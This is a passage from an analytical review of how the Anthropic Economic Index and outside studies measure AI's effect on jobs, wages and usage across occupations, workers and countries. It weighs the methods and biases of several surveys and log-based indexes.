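Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves judgement calls, but report that occupations keep nearly the same ranking under many alternatives. The ranking is therefore more dependable than any single percentage. All API requests count as automated, though the Index classes some of them as augmentation. Mouchel and colleagues also criticize the use of the 2023 ratings as a filter, because a task those ratings ruled out cannot count, however much people use Claude for it.

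Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry workers have 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no observed exposure. Across computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% but observed exposure is only 33%.

### What has happened to exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who have no exposure. Unemployment in the exposed group has risen slightly relative to the unexposed group since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the change is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a relative increase of about one percentage point, so it would probably have detected a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3%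 to 6%. It could easily miss an increase of a few tenths of a point, and it would miss any harm that AI did to both groups equally.

Young workers may be finding it harder to get jobs in exposed occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, relative to unexposed ones. Massenkoff and McCrory describe this as "just barely statistically significant", and they found no such fall among workers over 25. They examined several outcomes and groups, so one borderline result could be due to chance. The result is consistent with payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 6% to 16% fall in employment among workers of the same age in exposed occupations. Slower hiring may not raise unemployment, because young people who are not hired may stay in their existing jobs, take different ones or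 return to school.

Official projections are weakly consistent with this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected employment growth for 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory see this as some validation of their measure, especially because theoretical exposure alone shows no such relationship. But they also note that past government projections added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends, so the projections are a weak test of the measure.

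Outside economists have used the Index's data to study pay as well. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) counted an occupation as exposed if the share of its tasks that appeared in the first edition's data was above the median. They compared each exposed occupation with a mix of less exposed ones, weighted to have followed a similar path before ChatGPT. Up to August 2025, weekly earnings rose by an average of $89 more in exposed occupations than in the comparison mix, in 2010 dollars. The average effect on unemployment was 0.2 percentage points, which they treat as negligible.

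Chen and colleagues conclude that language models made workers more productive and that employers paid them more as a result. At least part of the measured increase may instead come from a change in the government survey. In April 2024 the survey stopped recording the highest earnings at a fixed cap and began using the average of the top 3% of earners. This would tend to raise measured pay in well-paid occupations, which are also the exposed ones, and the earnings gap widened most in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues mention the change but describe no correction for it, so the $89 may be too high.

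Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found a small positive correlation between exposure and income. Augmentation was correlated with higher wages and automation with lower wages. These correlations don't establish cause, since well-paid people may simply have work that lends itself to collaboration. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that all such comparisons are difficult because exposed occupations may differ in other ways, such as how much employers over-hired during the pandemic.

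### What users expect

In April 2026 Anthropic began the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, which asks a random sample of Claude users about their work. The company linked the answers to up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 9,700 people remained, of whom only 12% were women. Roughly 30% worked in computing, far above its share of American jobs, and another 23% were managers.

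More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience estimated the share of their tasks that AI can do today at about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and understanding context. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers may have more of the knowledge that is hard to put into a prompt, though they may also have more reason to believe they do.

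One in ten respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. Of these, 38% (about 4% of all respondents) gave AI as a reason. The 10% is slightly below the rate at which Americans lose jobs in a normal year, but Anthropic notes that knowledge workers in stable employment would usually face less risk than average. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%.

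Users who delegated more to Claude, measured by their share of automated sessions, were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, human contact and sense of meaning at work. The differences were largest for pay and finding a job. Their optimism is surprising if automation is a sign that a job is at risk, but people who are enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more and expect more from it. Anthropic found much the same pattern after adjusting for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough proxy for enthusiasm. People who lost a job to AI, or who found it useless and stopped using it, would also be less likely to appear in the sample.

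Of those surveyed, 86% said AI made them faster and 68% said they learned more with it. Heavy delegators reported learning about as often as everyone else. These self-reports do not settle whether delegation erodes skills, because people can feel that they are learning while they lose the ability to do a task unaided. Anthropic accepts that its data cannot rule this out.

The shortage of women matters because women used Claude differently from men. Even after Anthropic accounted for occupation, their share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, and they used Claude Code less. The survey's averages therefore mostly describe men who use Claude regularly, many of them in computing or management.

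## What outside surveys and re-analyses find

Anthropic's conversation records and survey cover only Claude users. Outside researchers have tested how far the results hold for workers in general, and whether other surveys and other companies' data show similar results.

### Reweighting Claude's users to match the workforce

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compare Claude's users with the workforce through a simple ratio:

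ratio = occupation's share of Claude conversations ÷ occupation's share of US employment

By their count, computing occupations accounted for 32% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 but only 3.4% of employment, a ratio of about 9.4. (Anthropic's figure of 35% would make it 10.3.) Food preparation accounted for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, a ratio of 0.08. Per worker, the records therefore contain over 100 times as many computing conversations as food preparation ones.

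The first edition of the Index already showed that some occupations use Claude far more than others. Yin and Ogut worry about how this imbalance affects research when economists use such data to study the whole workforce. They tried to remove its effect by workforce reweighting, which divides each occupation's score on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure by the ratio of the occupation's share of Claude use to its share of the workforce.

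They then ran two analyses with both the original and the reweighted scores. The first repeats Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison with official job projections. The second uses 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, to see whether employment in more exposed occupations changed after ChatGPT came out. The table gives the change, in percentage points, associated with a one standard deviation increase in exposure.

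| Outcome and exposure measure | Original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Projected job growth, 2024 to 2034: observed exposure | −0.70 | −0.38 |
| Employment in 2023 and 2024: observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.010 |
| The same, leaving out 2020 and 2021 | −0.003 | −0.020 |
| Employment in 2023 and 2024: Microsoft Copilot data | −0.191 | −0.110 |
| The same, leaving out 2020 and 2021 | −0.161 | −0.036 |

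Reweighting removes 45% of the link with projected job growth, though the rest is still statistically significant. It removes 93% of the employment effect, and the remainder is indistinguishable from zero. For Copilot, whose users look more like the workforce, it removes 42%. Yin and Ogut conclude that much of the apparent effect of AI exposure reflects who uses a particular product.

Reweighting also changes which occupations rank as most exposed. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are near the top of the original ranking, while customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead the reweighted one. The change would send 39% of a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund to different occupations. Even if the exact corrections are wrong, a government that used Claude data to decide who needs help could easily overlook people who rarely use Claude.

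### How far the correction can be trusted

The size of the correction is doubtful because observed exposure does not rise in proportion to use. Once a task reaches the threshold of 100 observations, its score depends on how much of the use is automated, regardless of volume. Programmers' heavy use of Claude therefore raises their score mainly by bringing their rarer tasks up to the threshold, but dividing by the ratio treats the whole score as inflated. At computing's average ratio, programmers' observed exposure would fall from 75% to about 8%, which is hard to believe. The rise of cashiers suggests that the reweighted score partly measures how many people an occupation employs.

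The employment result is also fragile. Without the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, the original effect for observed exposure is 0.003 points, which leaves almost nothing for reweighting to remove. Six of the ten exposure measures also fail a test of whether more and less exposed occupations were following similar paths before ChatGPT, although an earlier passage in the paper reports that none of seven measures fails. Yin and Ogut see the failures as further evidence that platform data reflect older differences between occupations. Their criticism of the measures is fair, but the failures also mean that none of the employment figures is a good estimate of AI's effect.

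Reweighting corrects only for which occupations appear in the data. Programmers who use Claude may also bring it an unusual selection of their tasks, and no available dataset can correct for that. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted results as the two ends of a range, which puts the true link with projected growth between 0.38 and 0.70 points. This assumes that task selection biases the result in the same direction as occupation selection, which they accept nobody can yet verify.

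The range also sits badly with their own model. They assume that errors in an exposure measure are unrelated to the other influences on jobs. For standardised scores, this implies:

estimated effect = true effect × correlation between the measure and true exposure

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so an imperfect measure can only understate the effect. Under that assumption, the true figure would be at least 0.70, which is at or beyond the edge of the range. If the assumption is wrong, the true figure could be smaller, but then the model no longer explains why reweighting should recover it.

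Yin and Ogut also compare Claude.ai with the API. When they rebuilt observed exposure from each source separately, the employment effect was negative for Claude.ai and positive for the API in all three samples, though none of the API estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. When they used plain shares of API traffic instead of observed exposure, the effect was negative, as it was for Claude.ai. They argue that the main difference between the two sources is their users, because both share a model and a classification method. But the records also differ, since an API record is a single request and reply, often sent by software, while a Claude.ai record is a whole conversation.

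Their argument that classification errors would affect both sources alike also relies on a mistaken account of Clio. They write that it places conversations and task descriptions in the same numerical space and matches each conversation to the nearest task. According to Anthropic, Claude instead works down a tree of tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) also describes the method as a tree search by a language model. Claude's choices depend on context, and a single API request often has less of it, so the errors may differ between the two sources.

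Massenkoff and McCrory had already acknowledged that their measure involves judgement calls, but reported that the ranking of occupations holds up under many alternatives. It also partly holds up under reweighting. The original and reweighted rankings have a correlation of 0.78, and the biggest changes are at the top. Yin and Ogut think researchers should keep using conversation logs, which they consider informative about what active users do, at a scale and frequency that surveys cannot match. They recommend publishing reweighted results beside the originals, which seems sensible as long as nobody treats the reweighted figure as the true one.

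### A benchmark that is also an ingredient

Economists often compare observed exposure with theoretical exposure, the share of tasks that a language model could in principle speed up. Mouchel and colleagues, who built their own exposure index, point out that the two are not independent. Anthropic filters its measure using the same 2023 ratings that define theoretical exposure, so observed use falls within the theoretical limits partly because of how the measure is built.

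Mouchel and colleagues tested how well the 2023 ratings identify tasks with recorded Claude use. Their score is the probability that the ratings place a task with recorded use above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ratings scored 0.766 across 3,391 tasks, but 0.543 among the 1,863 tasks that pass the filter. They are therefore of very little use for predicting which feasible tasks people bring to Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory disclosed that they combined the two sources, but any agreement between the sources is weak evidence for either.

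Mouchel and colleagues also found that using Claude data shifts measured exposure towards better-paid work. Their index averages the judgements of seven open AI models. Without Claude data, average exposure among the best-paid fifth of workers was 3.9 times that among the worst-paid fifth. When they adjusted the weights of the seven models to fit Claude use, it was 4.9 times. They recommend the version without Claude data for describing what AI can do, because people may prefer another tool for tasks that show little Claude use. They still regard usage as a helpful check on theory, since people may leave a technically suitable task to humans.

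### What workers say they use AI for

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed workers, including those who do not use AI. They combined four rounds of a national online survey between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 American adults, and weighted the answers to match the population. Each worker saw the ten most important O\*NET tasks for their occupation and ticked the ones they perform, then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI.

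By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Over the four survey rounds, more than 80% of occupations had an adoption rate above 20%, but only about 15% had one above 70%. About 40% of tasks had a rate above 20%, and none exceeded 70%. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". The task explained only 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, and adding differences between individual workers raised this to 44%. Conversation logs cannot show this variation, because people who don't use AI leave no conversations. The economy is also far from the full adoption that Anthropic assumes in its productivity estimates.

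A task's share of conversations is therefore a poor guide to how many workers use AI for it. Bick and colleagues break the share into three parts:

task's share of chats ∝ task's share of all work × adoption rate × chats needed each time

Suppose one task makes up 10% of all work, 20% of the people who do it use AI, and each use takes one conversation. A second task makes up 2% of all work, 50% of the people who do it use AI, and each use takes two conversations. Both tasks would have the same share of conversations (10 × 20 × 1 = 2 × 50 × 2), although adoption is two and a half times as high for the second.

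Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from three companies, using 332 task categories. The table shows the largest category in each source, as a percentage of AI use.

| Task category | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| Collect information from physical or digital sources | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 |
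| Direct organisational operations | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Ten largest categories in each source together | 22.2 | 53.0 | 46.0 | 60.8 |

They think the logs over-count generic tasks because the classifier usually doesn't know the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help analysing research data, the matching O\*NET task would be researching topics in the professor's field. A classifier with only the chat to go on may instead pick a general data-analysis task that belongs to other occupations. If it does, the Index will credit the conversation to the wrong jobs when it converts tasks into occupations. Handa and colleagues had checked what happens if a conversation can match up to three tasks, but that wouldn't help much if none of the three reflects the user's job.

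The clearest example is editing, which comes from ChatGPT. For Claude, one category, which the figures in the table imply is designing computer systems, accounts for 61% of the total squared difference from the survey. This could be a catch-all label, but Claude also attracts a lot of programmers, and Bick and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations. Claude's task shares were still the closest to the survey's, with a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot. When Bick and colleagues grouped the tasks into 37 broader categories, Claude's correlation rose to 0.54, so the Index's broad categories are probably safer to use than its detailed ones.

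The Claude data in this comparison come from the March 2025 release. Bick and colleagues state that no later update exists, but Anthropic has published several. Both AI and its users had changed by the time of the survey.

The survey is also an imperfect benchmark. Workers could choose only from the ten tasks on their screen, so a lawyer who uses AI to edit contracts could not report it as editing unless editing was listed. This surely helps explain the survey's 0.1% figure for editing. The survey also counts someone who uses AI for a task every week the same as someone who uses it all day.

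Bick and colleagues suggest that a list of basic activities, such as writing, would work better for classifying logs than O\*NET's detailed tasks. Writing was the most common use in both the ChatGPT logs and earlier rounds of their survey. Anthropic moved toward this approach in June 2026, when it began recording what Claude produces as well as the matching task. Its later releases also cover business use, which the March 2025 data leave out.

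### What happens to the output

A conversation log usually ends before anyone uses the result. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey about what happens after that point. The research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common work tasks in July 2026. The respondents came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses.

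Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. This is moderately good news for the Index, since it suggests that what Claude produces is often close to what people end up using. But only 6% of outputs needed no changes. Handa and colleagues had warned that users may edit Claude's answers after the chat, and these figures suggest that they nearly always do, at least a little.

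Workers rarely let AI do most or all of a task. The share who did was highest for designing computer systems or software, at 10%, and below 7% for every other task. The Index's automation shares on Claude.ai are much higher, at 43% to 49%, but they measure something different, since Claude can complete everything a user asks for in one conversation and still do only a small part of the task.

In Epoch AI's survey, workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, possibly because workers were doing more of them or doing them better. The survey did not measure how much time workers saved, so it cannot directly contradict Claude's average estimate of an 80% saving, but it suggests that savings are much less dependable than that average implies.

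One in five workers said AI now handles most or all of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The Index has no comparable figure, because a conversation doesn't reveal who would otherwise have done the work. Epoch AI notes that moving a task to AI doesn't necessarily mean anyone lost a job.

### Other chatbots and other countries

Somerstep and colleagues built an index that outsiders can check, using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in return for sharing their chats. They judged 47% of about 1.67 million distinct English conversations relevant to work and matched each of these to up to three O\*NET tasks.

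An analysis of the open WildChat data found, like Anthropic, that computing, the arts and science take up a much larger share of AI use than of American jobs, and that legal work accounts for surprisingly little AI use. But the largest group is the arts in WildChat and computing in the Index. WildChat also has less education and more protective services. Protective services has a larger share because the method matched translation requests to that group. In WildChat, people used AI for at least three quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's first paper. WildChat is smaller and includes many conversations with older models, so some of these gaps would exist even if both methods were perfect. The open data support the Index's broad picture of who uses AI, but not its exact proportions.

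Task shares differ more between commercial chatbots when tasks are defined in detail. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between Claude's and ChatGPT's task shares, and only 0.08 between Claude's and Copilot's. When they used nine broad categories, the correlation between Claude and ChatGPT rose to 0.94, but the correlation between Claude and Copilot was still close to zero (0.04). Differences in method contribute to these gaps, because OpenAI classifies single messages while Anthropic and Microsoft classify whole conversations.

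Using a different company's data can reverse a result about jobs. Yin and Ogut found that one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 1.50 points less projected job growth in Copilot data, but 1.74 points more in ChatGPT data. The ChatGPT figure is weak because OpenAI's public data divide occupations into only five groups. But workers' own reports of AI use, from Bick and colleagues' survey programme, gave a similar figure of 1.67 points more. The negative link Massenkoff and McCrory found with job projections may therefore be due as much to their measure as to AI.

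The companies' data agree more closely about countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimated how exposed 141 countries are to AI from the kinds of jobs their people do. These estimates explain 77% of the variation in Claude use per person, 81% in OpenAI's country rankings and 61% in Microsoft's adoption rates. The gap the Index finds between richer and poorer countries is therefore not unique to Claude.

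This agreement does not confirm any particular country's position in the Index. Microsoft estimates how many people use AI at all, Anthropic counts conversations, and OpenAI publishes only ranks. Murugan and colleagues also found that their exposure estimates add almost no information beyond a country's income and its share of white-collar workers. Anthropic had similarly cautioned that income may stand in for other causes of Claude use, and office work is a plausible one.
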